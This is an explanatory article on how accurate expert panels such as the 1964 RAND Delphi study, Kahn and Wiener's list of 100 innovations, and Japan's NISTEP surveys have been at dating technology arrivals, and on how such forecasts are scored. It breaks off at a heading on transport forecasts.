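# How accurate panels of executives, officials and experts have been about when technologies arrive

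## How panels forecast dates and how the forecasts are scored

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what a machine, material or process will be able to do, when it will appear and how fast people will adopt it. Some forecasters extend a measured trend, such as the growth of computing power, some build models, and others ask people who ought to know. The US National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* dates the modern practice to 1945, when a committee under the engineer Theodore von Karman surveyed future military technology for the US Army Air Forces. Since the 1960s, governments, companies and business forums have repeatedly asked panels of prominent people what year a given technology will arrive.

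An organiser chooses a panel's members for their position or expertise and asks when they expect technologies to arrive. The members may meet, but often they only fill in a questionnaire. Many of the years they named have passed, so anyone can check them. How accurate the forecasts appear depends a good deal on how the organiser asked the question and on what the reviewer counts as an arrival.

### Who sits on a panel and why anyone asks

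The RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that began as an adviser to the US Air Force, ran the survey that made the practice famous. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, according to their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). Just over half of those who answered were RAND staff and consultants. Gordon wrote decades later, in the handbook *The Delphi Method*, that the others included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Dennis Gabor.

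Japan's government surveys are far larger. For *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019), by NISTEP, a research institute under the science ministry, 74 experts listed 702 topics and 5,352 people replied. Other surveys mainly question business people. The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) surveyed 816 executives and experts from the information and communications industry. The head of a software trade association chaired the council behind the survey, and the council's members included managers from Siemens and General Electric and an adviser to the president of the European Commission. Companies also run their own panels. According to Brown's *Delphi Process* (1968), the American firm TRW asked 27 of its technologists what would happen in their fields over the next 20 years and ended up with about 400 dated events.

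The organisers ran their panels for different reasons. TRW wanted its planners to know which events might affect its product lines. The Japanese institute supplies material for the national science and technology plan, which the government renews every five years. The World Economic Forum's council wanted to get people thinking about the changes that software would bring and help them prepare. Gordon and Helmer argued that governments already rely on intuition to plan ten to fifty years ahead, so they may as well collect it systematically.

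A forecast can serve most of these purposes without being right. The National Academies judge a forecast by whether it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. That may be a sensible standard for a ministry, but it gives panel members little reason to care about the exact year. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation, looked for long-range forecasts to learn from and found that the people who ran or funded even the best-known studies it saw had apparently never checked their accuracy. Japan's institute is an exception, since it has regularly reviewed its old surveys.

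### How organisers put the question

The simplest kind of panel forecast is a questionnaire sent out once. The World Economic Forum's council wrote 21 statements, and for each one respondents picked a range of years, from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or chose "never". The organisers then averaged the replies. Because there was only one round, respondents could not change their answers after seeing what the others thought.

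In a Delphi survey, the same experts answer a questionnaire two or more times, and the organisers show them the group's earlier answers before each repeat. RAND researchers devised the method to replace the committee meeting, where a forceful speaker can sway the others and people hate to back down in public. Respondents therefore stay anonymous to one another. In an early trial, published by Dalkey and Helmer (1963) in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. Brown reports that the highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest at the start and about three times the lowest after five questionnaires.

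The 1964 survey took four rounds, roughly two months apart, and its panel on scientific breakthroughs shows how the steps fit together.

1. Members listed inventions that they thought both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. The organisers condensed the lists into 49 items.
2. For every item, each member spread probabilities over a series of future periods. From these the organisers worked out the year by which that member gave the item an even chance of having happened.
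3. The organisers announced the items on which the panel broadly agreed and invited objections. They sent back a selection of the others with the results so far, and asked members with unusual dates to explain them.
4. Members saw the majority's view and the dissenters' reasons, and answered once more.

In round two, the panel's median date for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, and half of the answers fell between 1972 and 1988. Gordon and Helmer treated this as agreement. The dates for other items changed a lot. The median for drugs that change personality was 2050 in round two, 2000 in round three and 1983 in round four. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the item between rounds and the panel's membership had changed, so they could only guess why the date moved.

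Repeating the questionnaire reliably narrows the range of answers. Across the RAND panels, the range covering the middle half of answers typically shrank to about five eighths of its original width. Yokoo and Koshiba report in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the second round of Japan's tenth survey pushed the date back by two or three years for around a fifth of the topics and narrowed the range for around half. NISTEP still used two rounds in its *12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2024), which covered about 836 topics up to 2055, and sent the second questionnaire only to those who had answered the first.

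It is much less clear whether the narrower answer is also a better one. Brown describes a RAND test that used almanac questions with known answers. One group went through four rounds with feedback, and a control group answered twice without it. The feedback group agreed more closely but was no more accurate. In another experiment, students using Delphi forecast 16 business and economic series one quarter ahead better than students using ordinary methods. Sackman reviewed the method for RAND itself in *Delphi Assessment* (1974) and called it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Gordon later conceded that a Delphi is probably no more accurate than any other expert opinion, and said its value lies in the ideas and reasons it draws out. The tests Brown describes concern known facts or the very near future, so they are weak evidence about forecasts of dates decades away.

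Some organisers set a date and ask panellists how likely the event is by then. RAND asked its panel on war prevention for the probability of another major war within 10 years and within 25 years. The median answer for 10 years was 10% in both June 1963 and January 1964. An advantage of this kind of question is that respondents must state how sure they are, which they don't do when they only name a year.

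### From many answers to one year

Organisers usually reduce a panel's replies to one expected date by taking the median (the middle answer when all are put in order) or the mean. Gordon recommends the median, because one extreme reply can shift the mean a lot. The result also depends on how the organiser treats answers of "never". Suppose seven people answer 2020, 2021, 2024, 2030, 2060, never and never. If "never" counts as the latest possible answer, the median is 2030. If the organiser drops the two "never" replies, the median is 2024 and the mean is 2031. RAND included "never" when finding the median, so its space panel's median for a military force on the Moon was "never". The World Economic Forum left such answers out of its averages.

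A single year also doesn't show how unsure the panel was. RAND asked some panels for the year by which they were 90% confident as well as the even-odds year. The 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far off, so an event with even odds in 20 years would reach 90% only after 36. And a median hides the forecasts of panelists who foresee a development better than the rest. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) gives the example of cloning farm animals from ordinary body cells. Japanese experts forecast it for 2015 in a questionnaire they answered just before Dolly the sheep was announced in February 1997.

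The wording of the item matters at least as much as the arithmetic. A first-use forecast is a prediction that somebody will do or sell something for the first time by a certain date, and a wide-use forecast is a prediction that a stated share of people, firms or products will use it by then. The World Economic Forum's list included both kinds, such as the first transplant of a 3D-printed liver and 10% of reading glasses being connected to the internet. Wide use requires prices to fall and millions of people to want the product, while a first use may require only one hospital.

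The Japanese institute now asks for two dates per topic, one for when the technology will exist and another for when people can use it in products or services. For cheap electric-car batteries that never need replacing, the experts said 2029 and 2032. Wide use can come much later than the second date, since a product can be on sale for decades before most people own one. Gordon warns against asking about two events in one question, such as the year when bicycles will be mostly plastic and in use for urban transport. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they had made a related mistake by asking for single dates for developments that are gradual by nature.

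### Ways of scoring

The realisation rate is the share of forecast technologies that exist at the time of a review, whatever year the panel named. Japanese reviewers use it, and class each topic as fully, partially or not realised. Yokoo explains that they did not compare expected with actual years because the year of arrival is often hard to pin down. This is a fair reason, but the rate measures whether the panel picked feasible technologies, not whether its dates were right. The rate also rises the later the review takes place, and it depends heavily on whether partial cases count. In the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), 28% of the topics in Japan's first survey had been fully realised after about 20 years, or 64% if partial cases are included.

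The on-time rate, a stricter measure, is the share of forecast technologies that arrived by the forecast date or within a stated margin of it. If a panel forecasts the date by which a technology has an even chance of arriving, as at RAND, about half of its technologies would arrive late even if it judged the odds perfectly, so 100 percent is the wrong benchmark.

A reviewer who knows when the technologies arrived can calculate a panel's average error in years. A forecast is too early if its date came before the real arrival and too late if its date came after. These terms are better than "optimistic" and "pessimistic" because not everybody welcomes every technology. Errors in opposite directions cancel in a plain average, so a panel that is ten years too early on one item and ten years too late on another has an average error of zero. A reviewer should therefore also give the average size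 of the errors regardless of direction. Errors can't be calculated yet for technologies that still haven't arrived, and leaving these out often removes the worst misses.

A ten-year error is also a bigger mistake when the horizon, the time between the forecast and the date it names, is short. Brown's almanac test measured error as the absolute value of log(x/T), where x is the group's median and T is the true value. If a reviewer applies this measure to horizons, a panel that forecasts 10 years for a technology that takes 20 is as wrong as one that forecasts 20 years for a technology that takes 40.

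The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the panel gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A panel that said 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% always gets 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by saying 100%. Average scores also depend on how hard the questions were. Open Philanthropy points out that a sports or weather forecaster may have a better Brier score than a forecaster of new social movements just because the subject is easier.

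An invented example shows how much the scoring rules can differ. In 1985 a panel forecasts that by 2005 hospitals will have a machine that reads X-ray images without a doctor. In 2012 hospitals start to use one that reads only chest images. A reviewer scores the forecast in 2015.

| Rule | Result for the 2005 forecast |
|---|---|
| Realisation rate, partial arrival counts | Success |
| Realisation rate, only full arrival counts | Failure |
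| On-time rate, no margin | Failure |
| On-time rate, ten-year margin, partial arrival counts | Success |
| Error in years, partial arrival counts | 7 years too early |
| Error in years, only full arrival counts | No figure yet |

A reviewer in 2010 would have recorded a failure under every rule that produces a result. Real items are often vaguer than this one. The 1964 survey predicted "reliable weather forecasts", and Open Philanthropy asks how accurate forecasts would have to be to count as reliable. Gordon's handbook lists "more reliable weather forecasts" among that survey's successes, but this wording is much easier to satisfy than the original.

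### Limits on any score

The organisers choose which developments a panel forecasts. At RAND the panel members proposed the items, but Gordon and Helmer used their discretion to pursue only 17 of the 39 on which the science panel disagreed. In Japan the 74 experts wrote the topics for the thousands who answered. An organiser who lists devices that already work in a laboratory will get a higher realisation rate than one who lists fusion power, even if the two panels have equally good judgement. Differences between panels' rates therefore partly reflect differences between their lists. A reviewer could correct for this by comparing each panel with a simple baseline, such as a trend line or a poll of educated non-experts from the same year, but Open Philanthropy found that such baselines seldom exist for the old surveys.

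All the rules above score only the technologies a panel listed, so a panel could have a perfect record and still have missed the most important invention of its period. Gordon and Helmer said that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs and had to concentrate on developments that people could extrapolate from the present. A reviewer could instead start with the technologies that did arrive and check whether the panel listed them, but would then have to decide with hindsight which arrivals were important enough to look for.

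## American forecasts of the 1960s for the year 2000

Two well-known American forecasts of the 1960s looked ahead to the end of the century. In the RAND survey of 1964, panels of experts gave a separate date for each development. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, analysts at a think tank, published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Eight judges scored that list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), and the computing forecasts did far better than the rest.

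### The RAND panels' dates

Gordon and Helmer divided their respondents into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. On average a panel returned 14.5 questionnaires per round, and between 36% and 53% of its members answered only one of the four rounds. The final medians therefore partly reflect which members were still answering.

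The table sets some of those medians against what happened.

| Development | Median date | Middle half of answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Intelsat's satellites covered the globe in 1969 |
| Cheap, simple birth control, such as a pill | 1970 | 1970–1983 | The pill went on sale in the US in 1960, and millions of women used it by 1970 |
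| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No power station runs on fusion |
| Control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | 2020s |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not achieved |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | French doctors reported the first clear success of gene therapy in 2000 |
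| A brain–computer link that extends intelligence | 2010 (automation panel), 2020 (science panel) | 1985–2600, 1990–never | Implants let some paralysed people control computers, but do not extend intelligence |

These eight forecasts are a selection, so their success rate means little, but in every clear miss the predicted date was too early. The gene therapy forecast, made 36 years ahead, was right to the year, although one such hit among dozens of items could easily be luck.

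RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) lists artificial organs and oral contraceptives among the forecasts that came true. Both partly existed when the panel answered. The pill had been on sale for about four years, and plastic tubes, heart valves and electronic pacemakers were already in use, according to one of the panel's questionnaires.

The space panel's forecasts were very accurate for the first few years and then poor. It forecast a crewed Moon landing between 1968 and 1970, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Gordon and Helmer used the panel's median forecasts to describe a 1984 with a permanent lunar base and completed crewed flights past Mars and Venus, and a 2000 in which people had landed on Mars. They attributed the panel's close agreement on events up to 15 years away to the firm timetable of the existing space programme, but there was no such timetable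 after Apollo.

The population panel chose to depart from the measured growth trend. Its median forecast for 2000 was about 5.1 billion people, well below what that trend would have given. The actual population was about 6.1 billion.

### Automation and machine intelligence

In Gordon and Helmer's study, nine of the automation panel's 25 items had median dates from 1974, for tracking every aircraft in flight, to 1979, for widespread automatic decision-making by management. The panel was about right on those that needed computers to store, find and send records. Lexis, a service for searching legal texts by computer, opened in 1973, and card companies began to check shoppers' credit electronically in the 1970s.

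The same group of nine included a language translator with correct grammar. The panel dated it about forty years too early, since software of that quality arrived only in the second half of the 2010s. The group also included office automation that would displace a quarter of the workforce, but American office employment grew through the 1970s. That early date mattered because nearly all the respondents considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. One respondent objected that the level of technology is unrelated to the level of employment.

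The question about machine intelligence changed between rounds. At first the organisers asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". In round three they asked when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. For round four they explained that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984 to 2000.

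No computer could do this in 1990 or in 2000. Systems that can read a varied set of printed questions and diagrams, and answer them at about that standard, arrived only in the 2020s. The panel forecast a wait of 26 years, and the actual wait was about 60. The round-three range just about covered the true date, but the round-four range missed it by more than twenty years. Some of the shift was reasonable because the clarification made the task easier, but the panel became more certain as its forecast became less accurate.

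Respondents' reasons help explain the error. A minority expected the machine within about 20 years because they thought researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. Computers were getting faster at a fairly steady rate, but nobody in 1964 had a method for recognising patterns in general, and forecasters could not predict from the trend in speed when someone would find one.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

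Kahn made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, a rival think tank, in 1961. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a review for Open Philanthropy, describes how the list came about. In October 1965 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a 30-member Commission on the Year 2000 to encourage research on alternative futures. At their first full session, the members decided that they needed a baseline of likely and possible developments from which to discuss policy. They asked Kahn, a fellow member, to compile it. He and Wiener put together *The Year 2000* (1967) from five years of work at the Hudson Institute.

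A commission of prominent people asked for the book, but nobody polled them on the 100 innovations. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each item one could find "a responsible opinion" that it was very likely before 2000. This is a much weaker filter than a panel's median forecast, because almost any idea has an enthusiast. The items also share a single date, so a reviewer can check whether each one arrived on time but can't calculate an average error in years.

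The authors said that they would probably agree with about 90–95% of the estimates. They also printed a second list of 25 less likely developments, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser reasons that they must therefore have given the items on the main list more than an 83% chance. Only about 45% of those items came true, so he concludes that the authors were hugely overconfident.

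The Brier score shows roughly how large the mistake was. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of 100 items, of which 45 come true, scores 0.45. Giving each item 83% instead scores 0.39. Both are worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

It seems fair to judge Kahn and Wiener's list as a forecast, because they headed it "very likely" and attached odds to it. However, their introduction denies that the book tries to predict any particular aspect of the future, and most of the book consists of scenarios that they said might be improbable.

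### How the judges voted

Albright recruited eight judges from industry and universities, with experience in a range of scientific fields. Each independently rated every forecast from 1 to 5.

1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that has come true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that has come true.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in, what were they thinking?

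Albright averaged the eight marks and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. Under this rule, a forecast with six 2s and two 3s fails with an average of 2.25, although three quarters of the judges thought it had come true. A forecast with four 1s and four 3s passes with an average of exactly 2, although only half of them thought so. Muehlhauser notes that, strictly, one shouldn't average marks of this kind, but doubts that doing so changed the overall picture much.

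The eight judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, so the 45% figure combines quite different totals. They agreed most on plainly worded forecasts, such as direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit or acquiring physical skills.

Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, also checked the list and got a result similar to Albright's. He judged that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close. He knew Albright's result beforehand, so the two scores are not fully independent. But he had reason to hope for a higher score, because he and his colleagues had found their own forecasts to be about 67% accurate.

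The four best-rated forecasts were pervasive business use of computers, cheap high-capacity communication, satellite broadcasting to homes and multiple uses for lasers. The lowest-rated were nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, inexpensive and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence, and two forecasts of human hibernation.

Albright sorted the 100 items into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, and no other field had much more than half correct. The Bell Labs summary of the study, also called *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), lists the other eight fields as infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle.

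### Why the computing forecasts did better

Albright's explanation is that computing and communication already had sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967 that forecasters could extend. Cheaper components also make experiments cheaper, so more people can try things, learn from them and make improvements that keep the trend going.

Luck might also explain the result, because the hundred items are spread over nine fields, or about 11 each. If the fields were equal in size and every item had the same 45% chance of being right, a given field would have nine or more correct forecasts about 1.5% of the time, and at least one of the nine fields would do so about one time in eight. This is not enough to dismiss the result, but it is a reason to look for other evidence.

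Loose wording doesn't explain the success of the best-rated forecasts. "Pervasive business use of computers" doesn't specify how many businesses or how much use, but by 2000 computers were so common in offices that the forecast would have met any sensible threshold. Satellite broadcasting was one of the most clearly worded items on the list, and it also did well. Missile defence only had to be "reasonably effective", yet it was still rated near the bottom.

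It is harder to tell how bold the items were. Large firms already used computers in 1967, so informed people at the time may have thought it a safe prediction that computers would spread. The judges' high marks suggest that they found the forecast impressive, but they judged it with hindsight. Muehlhauser points out that there is no poll of experts from 1967 to compare the list with.

The RAND survey is a partial test of Albright's explanation, because its automation panel forecast the same technology three years earlier. The panel did well on uses that needed only cheaper storage and transmission, such as searching legal texts and checking credit. It was decades too early on translation and IQ tests, which needed methods that did not yet exist. These results support a narrower version of the explanation. The falling cost of computing made some uses of computers predictable, but the arrival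 of machine intelligence was still about as hard to date as anything in medicine or energy.

The explanation is also hard to use for making forecasts. Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained and continuing trends, but in 1967 spaceflight seemed to have one too, and the RAND space panel had relied on it. Computing costs kept falling for the rest of the century, whereas the American space budget had already peaked in 1966.

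## Japan's government surveys since 1971

Japan's government has run a Delphi survey of experts about every five years since 1971, and reviewers have gone back to assess the old forecasts. The RAND survey and Kahn and Wiener's list were one-off exercises, so they can't show whether panels improve with practice. Yokoo, who worked on the Japanese surveys at NISTEP, wrote that no other country had such an unbroken series. Reviewers usually report that about 70% of the forecast technologies exist at least in part. That looks far better than the 45% that Albright's judges gave Kahn and Wiener, but most of the technologies counted in the 70% exist only in part.

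### Twelve surveys

The 1971 survey covered 644 topics and received 2,482 replies. By 1992, when NISTEP took charge, the survey had grown to 1,149 topics and received 2,385 replies. Each survey covers about the next 30 years, so the 1971 list ran to 2000 and the 1992 list to 2020. Many of the 1971 topics concerned daily life, such as housing, leisure and urban development, while the 1992 list had separate fields for elementary particles, space, and marine and earth science.

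The lists of topics have been shorter since. NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) covered 832 topics, and the latest survey, the twelfth, covered about as many. NISTEP published the twelfth survey's final report in March 2026. The science journalist Koiwai (2026) reports in *Coexistence Through Blending and Crossing Boundaries* that more than 4,700 experts gave their views for the Delphi part. Several European governments have borrowed the Japanese design.

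The respondents are mostly researchers. Of the 2,900 who answered in 2009 and 2010, 47% worked at universities, 29% at companies and 15% at public research institutes. Only 8% were under forty. By 2019 about two thirds were academics, according to the Institute for Future Engineering, which ran that survey's second questionnaire for NISTEP. Some respondents drop out between rounds. In 2019, NISTEP received 6,697 replies in the first and 5,352 in the second.

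Respondents now give two dates for each topic. The first is when the technology will achieve technical success anywhere in the world, and the second is when it will be in practical use in Japan. Checking the second date therefore requires knowing what Japanese hospitals or power companies are doing, and a technology that is common in California may still count as not yet in use.

### How reviewers grade the old topics

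Since 1992 the organisers have combined each new survey with a review of earlier ones. For the 2010 survey, the twelve panels that drew up the new topics also graded each topic from 1971 to 1992 as "fully realised", "partially realised" or "not realised", and gave a reason for each failure. A topic counted as partially realised if some of its parts had happened, or if it had happened from one point of view but not another.

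The review panels did not compare forecast years with actual years, since they often could not determine when a technology arrived. A traffic control system that gives smooth flow across a large city, for example, has no single arrival date. But the panels could have scored the topics that do have clear dates, such as a laboratory first making a solar cell above a given efficiency or a regulator approving a vaccine. Because they didn't, the longest series of technology forecasts in the world has no official on-time rate or average error in years.

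A later review of the surveys from the 1990s and 2001 relied more on documents. The Institute for Future Engineering first searched press releases and news reports for evidence that each technology existed. It then used an online questionnaire to ask NISTEP's network of experts about the unclear cases. People with experience of earlier surveys decided the final grades in meetings and interviews.

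The institute also counted a topic as "partially realised" if its definition was unclear and it had come about to some degree. A vaguely worded topic can therefore receive credit that it would not have received if worded precisely.

### What the 70% consists of

The Institute for Future Engineering collected the grades that each survey's topics received a little under 20 years after publication.

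| Survey | Topics | Year of review | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Weighted by the number of topics, about 18% were fully realised after this time, and about 71% were fully or partially realised. So roughly three quarters of the successes in the headline rate were partial.

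The share of topics fully realised fell with every survey, from 28% to 10%. The institute found that the mix of topics had also changed, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that Japanese experts became worse at forecasting. It sorted the topics by stage: understanding something, developing it, putting it to practical use and spreading it widely. Wide-use topics rose from 19% of the list in 1971 to 27% in 1992. Reviewers often rate these "partially realised" because their progress depends on social conditions and is hard to judge. Topics about understanding something, such as how the brain produces emotion, rose from 1% to 6%.

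The horizons changed even more. Short-term forecasts made up 24% of the 1971 topics and 32% of the 1977 topics, but under 2% of the 1992 topics. If a list has almost no short-term topics, fewer of them will have been realised after 17 years. The institute also noted that experts had rated the few fully realised 1992 topics as important, whereas many of the most important 1971 topics had failed. It did not estimate how much of the decline these changes explain, so some of it may be a real loss of accuracy.

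A realisation rate also ignores forecast dates. Experts in 1992 gave some topics dates as late as 2020, and any of these technologies still missing in 2009 lowered the rate even though the forecast could still come true. A 1971 topic with a forecast date of 1980 counted as a success in the 2010 survey's review even if it had arrived in 2005. The first effect understates the panels' accuracy and the second overstates it, and nobody has measured which is larger.

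Many of the partly realised topics were technologies on their way, though. When the panels regraded all five surveys together, about 70% of topics were at least partially realised. Yokoo reports that the fully realised share grows with time but the unrealised 30% hardly shrinks, so topics must be moving from partly to fully realised. Yokoo concludes that most of the unrealised topics are either impossible within a few decades or no longer worth doing.

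Yokoo regards the 70% as a sign that the surveys are fairly reliable, partly because the organisers deliberately include ambitious topics and sometimes rival technologies that can't all succeed. This defence is reasonable, since such a list should produce some failures, but it doesn't address whether technologies arrived when predicted. *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan* (Yokoo and Okuwada, 2012) makes a more modest claim, that the surveys are useful for showing the direction of technology in the distant future and that how useful they are varies by field.

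The later review also found a rate of about 70%, including partial cases. It covered 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the 2001 survey, 384 that had appeared only in the 1997 survey, and 147 from the 1992 survey that the earlier reviewers had graded as failures.

Those 147 topics make the result harder to compare with the earlier one. The rate for the other 1,449 would be about 77% if none of the 147 had arrived since, and about 67% if all of them had. Where the organisers had raised a topic's target between 1997 and 2001, the review also used only the harder version, though the easier one was more likely to have come true. The panels of the 1990s therefore did about as well as the earlier ones by this lenient measure, and perhaps somewhat better.

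### Results by field and reasons for failure

Health care, medicine, life science, environment and safety had the highest realisation rates when partial realisation counted. Information and communication technology had the highest rate of full realisation. Transport and energy had the lowest rates. The result for information and communication technology fits the American forecasts, where computing items also did well, and is a useful check on them because the Japanese lists are many times longer.

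Topics with early forecast dates arrived more often than those with late ones. Topics that experts had rated unimportant generally arrived less often, although quite a few in computing and communication did arrive. Importance ratings also change with the news. Koiwai reports that the rating for a portable sensor to detect infectious people, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 1.00 in 2019 to 1.44 in 2021, after the Covid pandemic began.

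Technical difficulty was the most common reason forecasts failed overall, and it accounted for more than 75% of failures in health and medicine. The 1992 panel expected an HIV vaccine by 2003 and treatments that stop cancer from spreading by 2007. The reviewers attributed both failures to technical problems. Cost mattered more in energy, transport, construction, space and the sea, and was the most common reason in some of these fields. For example, experts in 1992 expected power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it to be practical by 2005, but Japan's first such plant began commercial operation in 2013, about eight years later.

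Social obstacles featured more in the surveys of the 1970s, which asked more about cities and daily life, but they also prevented some technically possible developments forecast in later surveys. In 1992, experts expected Japan to carry out organ transplants at close to European and American rates by 2001 and to have a working method of disposing of high-level nuclear waste by 2009. Doctors elsewhere were already doing such transplants. The obstacles in Japan were public attitudes and law, and a panel of scientists has no special knowledge of either.

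Some technologies failed because something else did the job first. This happened most often in communications. The panels expected:

- a worldwide digital telephone network of the ISDN type by 2004;
- optical memory cards holding more than 10 gigabits, for digital books, by 1997;
- car navigation with fibre-optic gyroscopes by 2004.

People did get worldwide data connections, digital books and car navigation, but by other means. In these cases the panel foresaw what people would want but predicted the wrong devices. The reviewers counted these forecasts as failures, which is correct if they are judged on the device, but the car navigation forecast was right for someone who wants to know whether drivers will still need paper maps.

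The reviewers also had a category for low demand, which included electronic newspapers sent over broadcast signals and a way to program computers by voice. Experts in 1977 expected voice programming by 1996, but in the 2010 survey's review the panels decided that few people needed it. That judgment was out of date by the mid-2020s, when programmers could speak instructions to AI coding tools.

### Dates that kept moving

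The organisers repeat many topics from one survey to the next, sometimes rewording them, so readers can see how the expected dates changed. The table gives the forecast dates for three of these topics.

| Topic | 1971 | 1977 | 1982 | 1987 | 1992 | Grade in the 2010 survey's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the spread of cancer (metastasis) | Not asked | 1993 | 1999 or 2003 | 2002 or 2005 | 2007 or 2011 | Not realised |
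| City-wide control of road traffic | 1983 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 2003 | Only the 1982 version partially realised |
| Nationwide emergency medical system | 1986 | 1990 | 1997 | Not asked | 2003 | Largely realised |

For more than three decades, the experts forecast that doctors would be able to stop metastasis in roughly 15 to 20 years. In 1977 they thought it would take 16 years, and in 1992 they thought it would take another 15 or 19. The 2010 survey forecast that a suitable drug would be developed in 2023 and be in general use in clinics in 2032.

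There are two dates because the organisers put the same topic in both medicine and life science, and the two groups of experts answered separately. Their answers differed by three or four years each time. This is a rare measure of how much a date depends on who is on the panel, and the gap is small compared with the errors in the forecasts.

A technology can still arrive after experts push back its forecast date. They did so for the emergency medical system in survey after survey, and Japan largely built it. By the 2010 survey, the panels were now calling for a regional health system that could adapt to local differences, and gave 2021 as its date.

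A topic's wording can also keep it on the failure list after the need behind it has gone. In 1971 the experts expected solar cell materials with an efficiency above 20% by 1984, and reviewers graded this as realised. Later panels expected large-area cells of amorphous silicon, a cheap non-crystalline form, to reach the same efficiency by 1998 and then by 2004, but the cells missed both dates. The organisers stopped naming the material in 2010. By about 2020, cheap, ordinary panels of crystalline silicon exceeded 20%.

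### Technologies that came sooner than expected

The surveys also dated some technologies too late. Reviewers found that 20 to 30% of the topics whose forecast date was still in the future already existed, at least in part. Life science had the most. In the 1992 survey, experts dated 46 life science topics, nearly half of that field's list, later than 2010. The reviewers judged that 29 of the 46 had fully or partially arrived by the end of 2009. In energy and space, which also had many long-range topics, only one or two had.

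Cloning is the clearest case because it has an exact date. The 1997 panel expected the cloning of livestock in 2015, 19 years too late, although Dolly the sheep, born in July 1996, was already alive when the experts answered. The 1971 panel expected a way to breed identical laboratory animals from body cells by 2000. Researchers in Hawaii reported cloned mice in 1998, so that forecast was two years too late at a horizon of 29 years. Failed experiments in the 1980s had convinced many biologists that cloning a mammal from an adult cell could not work, which may have made the 1997 panel too pessimistic.

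Yokoo offers two explanations for the life science forecasts that were too late. Delphi surveys handle sudden breakthroughs badly, and experts may habitually assume that any large goal in medicine will take a long time. The metastasis forecasts are evidence against the second explanation, because the same fields also produced some of the longest delays. Biologists seem to have had trouble telling which of their long-term goals were close.

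The count of 29 also depends on the partial grades. Yokoo lists 13 topics of 1992, in all fields, that came more than five years early. Nine belong to life science or medicine, and the reviewers graded all 13 as partially realised. Some of these grades are easy to defend. The panel expected tourist trips around the Earth by 2016, and seven people had paid to visit the International Space Station by the end of 2009. Others are very generous:

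- Gene therapy that is practical for many inherited diseases was due in 2016. By 2009 no regulator had approved a gene therapy for even one.
- An AI that imitates the brain's thought process was due in 2017. In 2009 computers could not reliably name the objects in a photograph or hold a conversation.
- Human efforts that bring the Earth's heat budget into balance were due in 2016. In 2009 the planet was still gaining heat, and greenhouse gas emissions were near their highest level ever.

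The reviewers presumably gave credit for progress on part of each topic, such as better solar and wind power in the third case. Almost any active research field would meet that standard. Going by the grade, the 1992 panel's date for brain-like AI was at least eight years too late. But a reviewer who required a system that can reason through unfamiliar problems in words would date its arrival to the 2020s and conclude that the panel's date was several years too early.

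The evidence that panels date life science too late is therefore weaker than 29 out of 46 suggests. The cloning of Dolly the sheep still supports the claim, as do the modest results in energy and space. The same lenient reviewers graded those fields and found few early arrivals, so the difference between fields is probably real, even if the grading standard was poor.

### Transport forecasts under a stricter test

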